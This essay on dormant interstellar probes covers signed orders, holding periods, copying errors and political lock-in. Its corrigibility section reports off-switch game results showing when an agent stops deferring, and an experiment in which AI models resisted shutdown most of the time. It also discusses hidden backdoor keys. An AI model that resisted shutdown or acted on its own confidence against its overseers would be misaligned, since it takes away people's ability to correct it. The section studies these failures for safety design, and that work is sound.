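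The builders could also set fixed limits that no order can override. The code that Forethought proposes for its nightwatchmen, which bans astronomical suffering, is one example. Physical limits, such as a ban on dismantling planets or launching more probes, are easier for a machine to apply than moral ones because they need less interpretation. But if home can lift a limit with an ordinary order, so can an attacker who has captured home. If nobody can ever lift it, the builders have decided part of what to do with the star systems before the deliberation begins. They could compromise by requiring more signatures and a longer delay for any order that lifts a limit.

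### The holding period

A delay can protect against stolen keys and mistakes. After receiving a valid order, the seed prepares but takes no irreversible step for a holding period of H years. If a valid cancellation arrives within that time, the seed stops.

Distant seeds do not need a longer holding period. Suppose that home sends an order in year T and a correction δ years later. The order reaches a seed D light-years away in year T + D, and the correction reaches it in year T + δ + D. The gap between them is

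(T + δ + D) − (T + D) = δ

The same holding period works at any distance. If people at home discover a mistake after 60 years, their correction arrives 60 years after the order, whether the probe is at Alpha Centauri or in Andromeda. A holding period of 100 years is enough in both places, and nobody has to wait for a reply. In "Succession", by contrast, changes to a treaty with aliens become final only after the home galaxies confirm them, which takes a round trip of a billion years.

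For a seed in flight, the gap between an order and its correction is longer by the Doppler factor. A gap of 60 years at home becomes 104 years on the clock of a seed travelling at half the speed of light, and 846 years at 99 per cent. If the order arrives in flight, the holding period should begin when the seed lands. A correction sent within H years of the order will then always arrive in time.

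Cosmic expansion also stretches the gap. If a(t) is the scale factor introduced earlier, then

gap at the seed = δ × a(year of arrival) / a(year of sending)

For messages sent today, a gap of 100 years between them grows to about 107 years at a comoving distance of one billion light-years, 260 years at 10 billion and 1,100 years at 15 billion. At 10 billion light-years, a holding period of 100 years would cover only mistakes that home corrected within about 38 years, so the builders need to lengthen the period by the same factor as the gap. Near the event horizon, a seed might receive an order but never its correction, although for a correction sent 60 years later this affects only seeds in a shell about 60 light-years thick.

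Home could avoid these calculations by replacing the timer with a second message. The seed would act only after receiving a signed confirmation dated H years after the order. Motion and expansion would delay the confirmation just as they delay a cancellation, so any cancellation that home sent first would also arrive first. With a timer, an attacker who held home for one day could send an order and destroy the transmitters to prevent a cancellation. Under the confirmation rule, the attacker would also need to control the keys and a transmitter H years later. However, a seed would never carry out a genuine order if home fell silent before confirming it.

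Neither version works if the attacker holds everyone who could cancel. To guard against this, the seed could accept a cancellation from fewer keyholders than it requires for an order, say two out of nine, and some keyholders could live far from home. A keyholder r light-years away learns of a coup r years late, and the cancellation may have to travel up to r light-years further than the order did. The holding period must therefore be 2r years longer, or 20 years longer for keyholders ten light-years from home. But any two keyholders could then block every order for as long as they like.

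By Christiano's estimate of the losses from delay, a holding period of 100 years sacrifices little in return for protection against a sudden attack that people notice and can reverse. It gives very little protection against a ruler who stays in power for longer than the holding period, or if the deliberation is slowly corrupted until the people who might have objected agree.

### What bargaining partners can check

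If several groups are still negotiating on Earth while their ships fly ahead, each group wants to know what the others' ships will do. The commenter who proposed the signatures was unsure whether the groups could check this, and thought the scheme might need a lot of coordination beforehand.

Suppose two groups each launch seeds and later agree to divide the stars between them. Each group signs an order telling its own seeds to respect the boundary. But one group might have hidden a second verification key in its seeds, with a rule that a message signed with that key overrides all others. The hidden key could be as short as 256 bits. Testing would almost certainly not reveal it, because the inspectors would have to guess a message that triggers the rule.

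Inspectors would do better to examine the design. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that nobody can prove in general that a probe's AI will act safely when it deals with a more advanced alien AI. Bargaining partners might face a similar difficulty if they tried to predict a seed more intelligent than themselves. They could avoid part of it if a small, simple program checked every signature and controlled all the seed's heavy machinery, because people can prove much more about a short program written for inspection than about an arbitrary mind.

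They would also have to trust the hardware that runs the program. In "Succession", the aliens send blueprints for the computers that will run the negotiations, and they have studied the design closely enough to detect almost any tampering. The probe builds the computers exactly as directed because it has too little time to get around these precautions. The narrator remarks that anything would be possible with physical access to the hardware and more time. A seed has physical access to its own hardware throughout its wait, and it builds its receiver and spare parts where no inspector can see them. Even if the other group watched the star from home, it would learn of a breach only when the light reached it.

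The groups could instead build one fleet together, inspect every part of it, and have the seeds obey only orders that both groups had signed. Neither would then need to guess how the other's seeds might respond. But they would have to agree on the design, the keyholders and the fixed limits before the first launch, and either group could afterwards block every order by refusing to sign.

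## How a seed could act too soon, or wait for ever

Signatures stop strangers from commanding a seed, but a seed might also start building with no order at all. The opposite failure is a seed that goes on waiting when no order will ever come. Many safeguards against acting too soon make endless waiting more likely, so the builders have to weigh the two together. (Except where a source is named, the safeguards, examples and calculations in this section are the reference's own.)

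### Damage to the stored rules

The limits on a seed's behaviour are stored in its memory, where radiation can corrupt them. One altered number could raise the limit on its collectors from 1,000 square kilometres to a billion.

The usual protection is to keep several copies of the rules and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going bad in a year, and the seed compares and repairs its copies annually. With three copies, the chance that two go bad in the same year is about 3 × 10⁻¹². With seven copies, four must go bad together, so the chance falls to about 4 × 10⁻²³. Better hardware would help too. *Immortal Interstellar Probes* (Wentworth, 2018) describes prototype chips from NASA and a Korean institute that have repaired their own radiation damage between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

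These odds hold only if the copies fail independently and the circuit that compares them keeps working. One faulty repair program could overwrite all seven copies. A broken part may also switch a machine on instead of off. Wentworth recounts that the amateur radio satellite AMSAT-OSCAR 7 stopped transmitting in 1981, when its battery short-circuited, and started again 21 years later. The battery had failed in a different way that let the solar cells power the satellite directly.

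The builders could go further by encrypting the plans for planet-sized industry and sending the key only with the order from home. Damage to the rules could not then release the plans. But the seed still needs enough general skill to build a precise mirror a kilometre wide, and a clever controller might work out the missing plans for itself. If home never sends the key, no one can use the encrypted plans.

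### Copying errors over generations

Seeds that copy themselves could also pass on mistakes. In their 1983 reply to Tipler, the astronomers Sagan and Newman gave this as a reason never to build such machines. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), they feared that a mutation could remove the limit on copying, and that the mutants might destroy the home world or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more of themselves. Tipler had already conceded the danger in the paper they were attacking, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design the machines so that a mutated copy never works.

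Wiley agrees with Tipler and compares copying probes to cell division. Filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, one per star, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime. Even without good engineering, he argues, the risk of a runaway probe should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. This assumes that copying a probe is as reliable as dividing a cell. Cells became reliable through a very long history of failed lineages, which probe designers would not have. The comparison also covers only copying errors, but a dormant seed can go wrong in any year of its wait.

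Tipler's answer looks right for errors in the data, though. If each new copy hashes its rules and compares the result with a 256-bit value from home, a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing this check. Over 10¹¹ copies, the expected number of undetected errors is about 10⁻⁶⁶.

Machines also make physical errors, which no code can catch. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that slightly inaccurate tools make slightly worse tools, "without a single bit being changed" in the computers. In his toy model, a probe's working condition after n generations is

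S(n) = qⁿ

and the time it needs to copy itself is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here S_d is the condition at which copying fails altogether, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5 per cent of its function (q = 0.95), that copying fails when function falls to 10 per cent of the original, and that the first copy takes 500 years. If stars are five light-years apart and probes fly at a hundredth of light speed, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They stop for good after about 45 generations, 225 light-years from home.

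Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this decline, as living cells do, by making parts accurately enough. He argues that nobody would choose the extra accuracy, because builders who live a few thousand years at most would prefer probes that copy quickly. That argument is weaker for seeds, which are meant to serve decisions made much later. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a personal blog post, sensibly concludes that a self-copying machine must protect its data with error-correcting codes and its parts with measurement and testing.

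Kowald's worn-out probes stop working rather than running out of control, so physical decay mainly risks losing the claim to a system. The exception is decay in the lock that restrains the seed. A copy with a broken lock can build as well as any other, and it would leave more descendants than a copy that obeys. Testing how well it builds would not reveal the fault, so each parent should test the lock directly by giving the new copy false orders and checking that it refuses them. However, a parent whose own lock or test equipment has failed will approve faulty copies.

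These problems are smaller when there are fewer generations of probes. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs two or three, and Kowald's probes would still have 86 per cent of full function after three. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University whose work Centauri Dreams reviews, estimates that 24 generations and 424 billion probes would fill the galaxy. If each generation lost 5 per cent of its function, the last would have 29 per cent left. Seeds that come directly from home and are not allowed to copy themselves avoid the problem, except in the spare parts they make for themselves.

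The builders could also limit copying physically. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) discusses whether a probe could make everything it needs without "vitamins", meaning parts it brings from home. If it could not, a seed with enough special chips for eight copies could make only eight, even if its rules failed. But repairs would use the same stock, perhaps for 10,000 years.

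### Triggers that go off by mistake

Random noise has practically no chance of forming a valid signature, so the triggers to worry about are those that need no signature, such as clocks and sensors. Suppose the launch rules let a seed act if it receives no message for 100,000 years after landing. In the earlier example of a seed that flies to Andromeda at 99 per cent of light speed while people deliberate for a million years, the order arrives about 975,000 years after the seed lands, so the seed would have acted about 875,000 years too soon.

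Home can prevent this by sending a signed "keep waiting" message every year from launch onwards. A seed at its target then receives one message a year, however far away it is (ignoring cosmic expansion), and measures any silence from the last message it received. It can therefore tell whether home is still undecided or has stopped sending.

A seed that stops receiving signals from home cannot easily tell whether home is dead or its own receiver is broken. It can check whether its telescope still picks up known stars, and whether other seeds nearby have also lost the signal. Even if the signal has really stopped, it may resume. According to Wentworth, the satellite LES-1 went quiet in 1967 and a British radio amateur picked up its signal in 2013.

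### A defence clause without a limit

Rules that let a seed defend its system without asking home need an upper limit. A rule such as "build whatever is needed to protect the system" has no limit, because more collectors and weapons nearly always make the system a little safer, so a seed could take the planets apart without breaking the rule.

Tying a seed's response to the threat may not prevent runaway building. Suppose two rival seeds in one system each have 1,000 square kilometres of collectors and a rule to stay 10 per cent ahead of the other. If they take turns expanding, one turn a year, they will have built enough collectors to enclose a Sun-like star after about 330 years. A rule to match the rival exactly would be stable with perfect measurements, but if each seed overestimates the other by 10 per cent, the result is the same.

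A fixed ceiling stops this kind of race, and the rules can also require a seed to take down its extra defences once a threat has passed. But a rival who knows or guesses the ceiling can work out how much force to bring. The builders must therefore choose between losing some systems and allowing some seeds to grow without orders.

### An agent that prefers to act

A seed may need a capable AI to find ore, repair itself and judge threats. That AI could work as designed and still conclude that acting is better than waiting. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown from its operators. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and tends to repair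 safety measures that break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, which for seeds has to cover every copy.

Most goals work against these conditions, because an agent that is switched off cannot pursue its goal. Soares and colleagues tried to adjust the goals themselves. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best Soares's group could obtain was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

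The off-switch game offers a positive reason to wait. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but does not know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Compared with the better of the other two moves, the robot gains

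E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting, where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot believes that U could have either sign.

Suppose a seed estimates that development has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 8, because home would stop development if it were bad. If the seed becomes 99 per cent sure that development is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so it has little reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is certain how much a human values its action will defer only if the human is perfectly rational.

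Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how much confidence is too much. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the human chooses, the agent stops deferring when

|μ| > σ²/(2β)

If μ is positive, the agent acts, and if μ is negative, it switches itself off. Halving the uncertainty reduces the threshold to a quarter, so an agent that keeps learning may cross it without malfunctioning. Agrawal and colleagues also find that agents that would each defer on their own can fail to defer as a group. Two agents cannot fail this way if the values of their actions add up, but they can if the actions affect each other. Seeds at separate stars might come close to the additive case, but rival seeds in one asteroid belt would not.

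Private knowledge also weakens deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has file-deletion code that suits either an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system is running. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, but 1.75 if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which can crash the computer. The best policy for both sides therefore includes acting without permission, even though the assistant shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. A limited communication channel between the two can even make the assistant defer less. A seed would know far more about its star system than home does, and could consult home only over a slow link.

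Another approach is to put obedience first. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no agent with a single reward to maximize can meet all of Soares's conditions in every setting. He gives the agent five objectives in strict order: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and, last, doing its task. He proves that this makes the agent corrigible for a single decision. For repeated decisions, he proves a limit on the chance of failure that holds even if the agent learns its objectives imperfectly, and any agents it creates inherit the same objectives.

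That limit loosens with every round. By this reference's reading of its conditions, the theorem applies only if the agent counts each round for less than a ninth as much as the one before. The limit then loosens more than ninefold per round, and after ten rounds it is over 400 million times as loose as after one. It provides no assurance over a wait of thousands of years. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules after someone has tampered with it. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so a seed could keep testing its near future but could never certify its whole wait.

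Thorstad thinks this literature overstates the difficulty. Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if it keeps running will stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that a request to stop gives the agent new information. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. His objection is less reassuring about seeds, because they have to hold back for centuries without anyone asking them to.

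Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models kept going between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When a prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the figures fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but a seed would need a failure rate far below 2 per cent.

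Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to be indifferent to how long they run. The agents collected coins on a grid where pressing a button extended the game, and they learned to choose between short and long games at random while collecting coins efficiently in either. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up any benefit that comes from running longer. That loss might be minor for a seed that is supposed to do very little, but such an agent also has no reason to keep itself in repair.

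### When the overseer is thousands of years away

The off-switch game assumes that there is only one round, that the human is rational, and that the agent loses nothing by waiting for an answer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, shows that small changes to any of these assumptions can produce an agent that does not defer to the human. (CIRL is the theory behind the game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) With more rounds, for example, an agent that shuts down loses everything it could have learned and done later. None of the three assumptions holds for a distant seed, since it faces many decisions, its overseers may change beyond recognition, and a reply takes at least two years for each light-year of distance.

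In the earlier example, acting was worth 4 and waiting 8. If delay loses a billionth of the value each year, as Christiano estimated, the seed would prefer to wait even hundreds of millions of years for the answer. If the builders gave it a discount rate common in economics, say 1 per cent a year, it would wait no more than about 70 years. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit would be two years. The safeguard therefore includes a low discount rate, which the builders have to set before launch.

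The chance that no answer will come matters even to a perfectly patient seed. If waiting is worth nothing when no answer comes, the seed in the first case will act once it thinks home is more likely than not to stay silent. If the seed is 99 per cent confident, a 1 in 50 chance of silence is enough to make it act.

A long wait also gives the seed time to become confident. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide. A seed with a library of human thought and 10,000 years to study it has such a source.

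The builders would do better not to rely on the AI's beliefs at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* presents Ryan Carey's argument that obedience to shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as one small module working correctly. The short program described earlier, which checks signatures and controls the heavy machinery, would be such a module. But the AI makes the seed's spare parts, and over centuries it could build new machinery outside the module's control.

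### How low the failure rate has to be

If seeds fail independently at a constant rate, then

expected early actors = number of seeds × yearly failure rate × waiting time

With 10¹¹ seeds, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, and a wait of 10⁴ years, the total exposure is 10¹⁵ seed-years. To keep the expected number of seeds that act too soon at 0.01, the failure rate must be 10⁻¹⁷ per seed-year. Each seed in a smaller fleet can be much less reliable and still meet that target.

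| Seeds | Waiting time (years) | Yearly failure rate for 0.01 early actors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10¹¹ | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10¹¹ | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

At a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁷ per year, a single seed would run on average for about seven million times the present age of the universe before failing. Engineers could not confirm this rate by testing, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ seed-years without a failure, equivalent to a billion test seeds running for 300 million years. They would have to derive the figure from an analysis of the design.

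Such an analysis cannot rule out mistakes that all the seeds share. Suppose the common design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes every seed act early. The expected number of seeds that act early is then 100 million, however many copies of the rules each seed keeps. For example, a 32-bit counter of seconds runs out after 136 years. If it controlled a waiting period, every seed built with it could wake in the same year.

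The builders could have separate teams design several controllers and require them all to agree before the heavy machinery starts. If two controllers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fault, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The real risk would be higher, because the teams would work from the same specification and make some of the same mistakes. Every seed has to carry all the controllers. If ten designs each controlled a tenth of the fleet instead, the chance that at least one was faulty would rise to about 1 per cent, although fewer seeds would fail at once.

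The target should be stricter if a seed that acts too soon can spread to other systems. If each such seed ruined only its own system, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per year would mean losing about one system in a million over 10,000 years, which many people would accept. If a single one could take over the galaxy, even 10⁻¹⁷ per year might be too high.

### Whether other seeds could contain an early actor

Suppose dormant seeds are five light-years apart and one starts to develop its system. Its neighbours cannot detect this for at least five years. If one of them has an interceptor ready that flies at half the speed of light, it arrives in year 15 at the earliest. By then, at the average growth rate in the Mercury model, the first seed has expanded its collectors from one square kilometre to about 100 million square kilometres.

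Catching its descendants would be no easier. Wiley argued that mutant probes could not catch the ordinary probes they prey on unless they were faster, because the prey spread outward in all directions at top speed. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) reaches the same conclusion. By the same reasoning, police probes could not catch a rule-breaker that has unclaimed space ahead of it.

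An early actor in the middle of the fleet has no empty stars to flee to, and its neighbours could try to defend themselves. If it finishes dismantling a planet in year 31 and launches probes at half light speed, they reach the nearest stars in year 41. A neighbour that noticed as soon as the first light arrived, in year 5, would have 36 years to prepare, long enough to dismantle a planet of its own. Its preparations would probably stop a few small probes, but perhaps not an attack powered by a whole star.

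But this kind of containment requires the neighbours to develop their systems without orders. Their own neighbours would then see several seeds building and have to decide whether those were defenders or more rule-breakers. A false alarm could wake the whole fleet, one star after another, at nearly the speed of light. The rules could require seeds to confirm an alarm with several others and limit how much they build in response, but both precautions would give a real rule-breaker more time.

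Guards in the same system would be far more useful, since they could notice a problem within hours. Three seeds of different designs could watch one another, with any two allowed to disable the third. But this would triple the number of seeds that might fail, and two faulty seeds could disable the only working one.

### When home falls silent

Home might stop sending messages because a disaster has destroyed it or an attacker has captured it. A home that is still undecided can keep sending its yearly messages, so indecision need not cause silence. Some seeds may never be able to receive a decision, because they will be beyond the event horizon for any message home could send after deliberating.

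Many writers on self-copying probes see the probes' independence from their makers as an advantage. Wiley calls them practically immune to the death of the society that built them, and Ellery expects them to keep spreading after their makers have gone. A reader of Centauri Dreams replied that one of the simplest and safest ways to control copying is to make it depend on a signal from the senders. The expansion would then end if the signals stopped.

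Copying is only part of the choice, though. A seed that already holds a system could follow any of four defaults.

| Default | If home is gone for good | If home later resumes sending | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever | Nobody ever uses the system | The seed obeys as planned | Wear, and a growing chance of premature action |
| Act on preset values | The system serves the values of the launch date | The order arrives too late | A false silence triggers development |
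| Deliberate on board | Artificial minds decide what to do | Home may find that the seed has already decided | The seed's own reasoning may go wrong |
| Dismantle | The system is left alone, or open to others | Home has to send another probe | A false silence destroys the claim |

Waiting for ever is the easiest default to undo, but the risk that some seed will act too soon builds up over time. If each seed has a 10⁻¹⁷ chance per year of doing so, a fleet of 10¹¹ seeds would average one early action in a million years and ten in ten million. Most seeds may not last that long. A metallurgist writing for Centauri Dreams doubts that any known material strategy would keep a probe working through even 10,000 years of travel, and suspects that ageing is a more serious obstacle than the laws of motion.

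If a seed has preset values to act on when signals from home stop, somebody's wishes will count even if home is gone. But anyone who prefers the preset plan to the likely result of deliberation then has a reason to cut off those signals. The builders could weaken that motive by choosing a default that nobody much wants, but the seed would also carry out that default if the signals stopped by accident.

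If a seed's own minds deliberate on board, the answer doesn't have to be fixed in advance, but the seed has to carry minds able to judge what a star system is for, and a lock that those minds can open. Separate seeds may also reach different conclusions. A question and its answer take ten years between seeds five light-years apart, and about 200,000 years between seeds on opposite sides of the galaxy. Unless the rules make the seeds wait for one another, the first to decide will make the choice for the rest.

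A seed that dismantled itself would destroy its tools and plans and leave nothing that could start building later. This suits builders who fear misuse of the system more than losing it. Self-dismantling would also let a rival remove every claim by silencing home for long enough.

A long delay before any default takes effect makes false silences less dangerous, because home could recover and resume sending in the meantime. Waiting 100,000 years after the last valid message would lose about one ten-thousandth of the total value by Christiano's estimate, and at the failure rate used above, an expected 0.1 seeds would act too early. A delay cannot help if the receivers have failed, so the seeds in a region should compare what they have heard before any of them acts on the silence.

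## What the launch already decides

A seed's launch rules can leave open what its star system is for, but they have to specify whose orders the seed obeys. Launching seeds may therefore move lock-in somewhere else instead of avoiding it. (Except where a source is named, the examples, the calculations and the inventory of launch rules in this section are the reference's own.)

### Aims and authority

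Lock-in of aims fixes what the resources are for, while lock-in of authority fixes who may decide and by what procedure. A probe that starts building its makers' idea of paradise as soon as it lands locks in aims, at least for that star. Dormant seeds postpone the lock-in of aims, but each one carries a verification key and a rule about which signatures count, so launching them largely locks in authority.

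Authority probably matters more, because whoever has it can lock in aims later. A ruler nobody can remove may still have an open mind about what to do with the stars, but everyone else then depends on that ruler's willingness to listen.

How much a launch locks in depends on how lock-in is defined. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call a feature of the future locked in at some moment if people were notably uncertain before that moment about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose power to make changes counts.

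Suppose that seeds obey any five of nine keyholders, and that five can also vote to replace the others. All of this can be changed, so little is locked in under Ord's definition. But keyholders tend to choose successors who resemble them, so under the other definition the launch has already narrowed down who will decide. That definition also has a weakness, as its authors admit, because it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

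Finnveden and colleagues also count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and can never coordinate again. Seeds avoid this if they all obey one home, but rival fleets under different governments might not.

### How a locked-in state lasts

Past governments fell to invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove most of these causes. An institution could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

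An institution would first have to store its values in enough detail to settle dilemmas it had never considered. It could preserve a whole mind and put new questions to it, which nobody can do with the writers of the Bible. Error correction would keep the record intact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

The institution would then have to stop the values from drifting as its machines learned new things. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the stored mind, brief each one differently, and compare their answers. It could reset its workers often and have systems with less exposure to new information supervise them. If it feared change enough, it could even forbid the kinds of philosophy that might unsettle it.

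Finally, it would have to keep others from overthrowing it, by watching for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or leaving to settle unclaimed space.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing drift than about the other two steps, but they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, lists stability over billions of years among the weakest points of the blog's own series on AI and calls the series' treatment of it hand-wavy. Some evidence also suggests that removing one cause of change would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

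The techniques for keeping a seed dormant are much the same as those for making a regime last. A seed has to preserve its rules for thousands of years, test its copies, and stop its AI from reasoning its way out of the rules. Engineers who could build seeds that reliable could probably also build a lasting regime. The more faithfully the seeds obey, the more secure their commander is.

Finnveden and colleagues do see a good use for such stability in an institution that could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Building one might take some of the same procedures as locking in narrower values. A dormant seed would ideally be an institution of this kind, with a signed order as the only endorsed source of change. Whether reflection leads to the order depends on politics at home.

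William MacAskill describes how those politics could go wrong in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He defines persistent path-dependence as an effect that could easily have turned out otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. He prefers the term to "lock-in" because in some of the most important cases the people in power could change course but never will. Those people might not die, and they might design the next generation, human or artificial, to approve of them, so they would not need to suppress anyone.

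Nobody has to arrange all this at the start. The essay describes a government that secures its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If h(s) is the risk of losing power per year at time s, then

chance of still holding power after t years = e^(−∫ h(s) ds), taken from s = 0 to t

If the risk falls quickly enough, the integral stays finite and the rulers have some chance of lasting for ever.

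Rulers who face a constant 1 per cent risk each year of losing the keys to the seeds have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping them through a deliberation of 1,000 years. If instead each period in power is twice as long as the one before, starting at ten years, and the yearly risk falls to a quarter of its previous level each time, the risks for the successive periods are about 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The rulers then have about an 82 per cent chance of never losing the keys. Along with more time to think, a long deliberation gives whoever holds the keys more time to become impossible to remove.

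Seeds could even help such rulers, since dormant seeds around every nearby star would leave dissenters nowhere to settle.

### What the launch rules settle

A later message can change any rule that the builders left open to change, but it may arrive too late. Light reaches the star sooner than the seed does, and the difference in travel time is how long after launch a new rule can be sent and still arrive before the seed lands. For a star 1,000 light-years away, that is 1,000 years if the seed travels at half light speed and about ten years if it travels at 99 per cent. A rule that arrives after the landing cannot undo what the seed has already done under the old one.

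| What the launch rules settle | Can a later message change it? | When the change comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Who may instruct | Yes, if the current keyholders agree | When they refuse, at any distance |
| How shares are divided | Yes, while the seeds still obey a common authority | Once an owner has its own keys or a large industry |
| What a seed may alter while it waits | Yes, for future work | Once the seed has landed and altered it |
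| How a seed treats rivals | Yes, for later encounters | Almost always for the first encounter |
| How a seed treats alien life | Yes, if the seed stops and asks | Once the seed has disturbed it |
| What silence means | Yes, while home can still send | Once home is gone or the seed is out of range |

Changing who may instruct the probes takes almost no energy, since a new key is only a few hundred bits, but it is politically difficult because the people who would lose authority have to sign the order. The builders could limit their hold by making their authority expire. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, recommends explicitly temporary commitments for decisions that people are not yet wise enough to make, including how to use space. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.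 Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Keys to the seeds could likewise expire every 20 years unless a public vote renewed them. Like the yearly "keep waiting" messages, the renewals would arrive on schedule at any distance. Forethought warns that people may spend a great deal competing for influence each time a commitment comes up for renewal. Seeds also have no way to observe the vote itself. They can only check a signature from whoever certifies the result, which gives the certifiers the final authority. The builders can add layers of appeal, but whoever decides the last appeal would still have that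 authority.

The division of shares may be harder to change than the keys. Forethought points out that if star systems are easy to defend, the first allocation could last indefinitely, and any later trade would start from it. Under "finders keepers", that allocation would reflect who was powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour whoever was richest, and even a principled procedure could rest on the wrong principles. MacAskill thinks defenders of star systems would more likely than not have the advantage, but he is not confident. He also notes that even if ownership never changed, ideas could still spread and change what the owners want.

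If every group launches its own seeds, each group's share of the stars depends on how many seeds it can launch in one particular period. A group that launches 80 per cent of the seeds holds 80 per cent of the claims, and two smaller groups might hold 10 per cent each. An equal division later would require the largest group to give up more than half of its claims. A common fleet could leave the shares open until deliberation ends, but whoever controls that fleet would then control every share.

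The rule on what a seed may alter is easy to leave open to later change if the list of permitted alterations is short. A later message can't restore an asteroid that a seed has dismantled, but few people would mind the loss. If the list lets a seed dismantle planets in an emergency, the builders may decide much more at launch than they intended.

A seed that meets a rival doesn't have time to ask home for instructions. Even at Alpha Centauri, a question and its answer take 8.6 years, during which a rival growing at the average rate in the Mercury model would expand its collectors about 40,000-fold. The rules set at launch will therefore almost certainly determine what happens to the first rival, though home can still decide how the seed should treat the next one.

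Decisions about alien life may be able to wait longer. A seed that finds microbes under the ice of a moon can stop and request instructions, as Barlow's probes would. But somebody has to decide before launch what counts as life and how thoroughly the seed must search before it touches anything, because it won't request instructions about an unfamiliar organism it fails to recognize.

The rule on silence applies only when home can no longer send messages, so the last version a seed received is final. Home should therefore send an updated default whenever its views change during the deliberation. If a disaster destroys home in year 600, a seed that has already landed will follow the best guess of year 600 instead of the guess made at launch.

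### Four possible conclusions

Seeds keep choices open only if they can carry out whatever the deliberation concludes. Four very different possible conclusions illustrate how far they can do this.

Suppose first that people decide to fill the star systems with happy minds. Seeds suit this purpose well because each has material, energy and a small base, and the 10,000 years of lost starlight are only about a millionth of what the star will ever emit. The order might have to include new software, though, because nobody at launch knew which kinds of mind to make. If the builders had limited seeds to a list of stored plans, to protect against a captured home, the seeds could carry out this decision only if someone had anticipated it. The builders would also have had to give home a way to lift any ban on dismantling planets.

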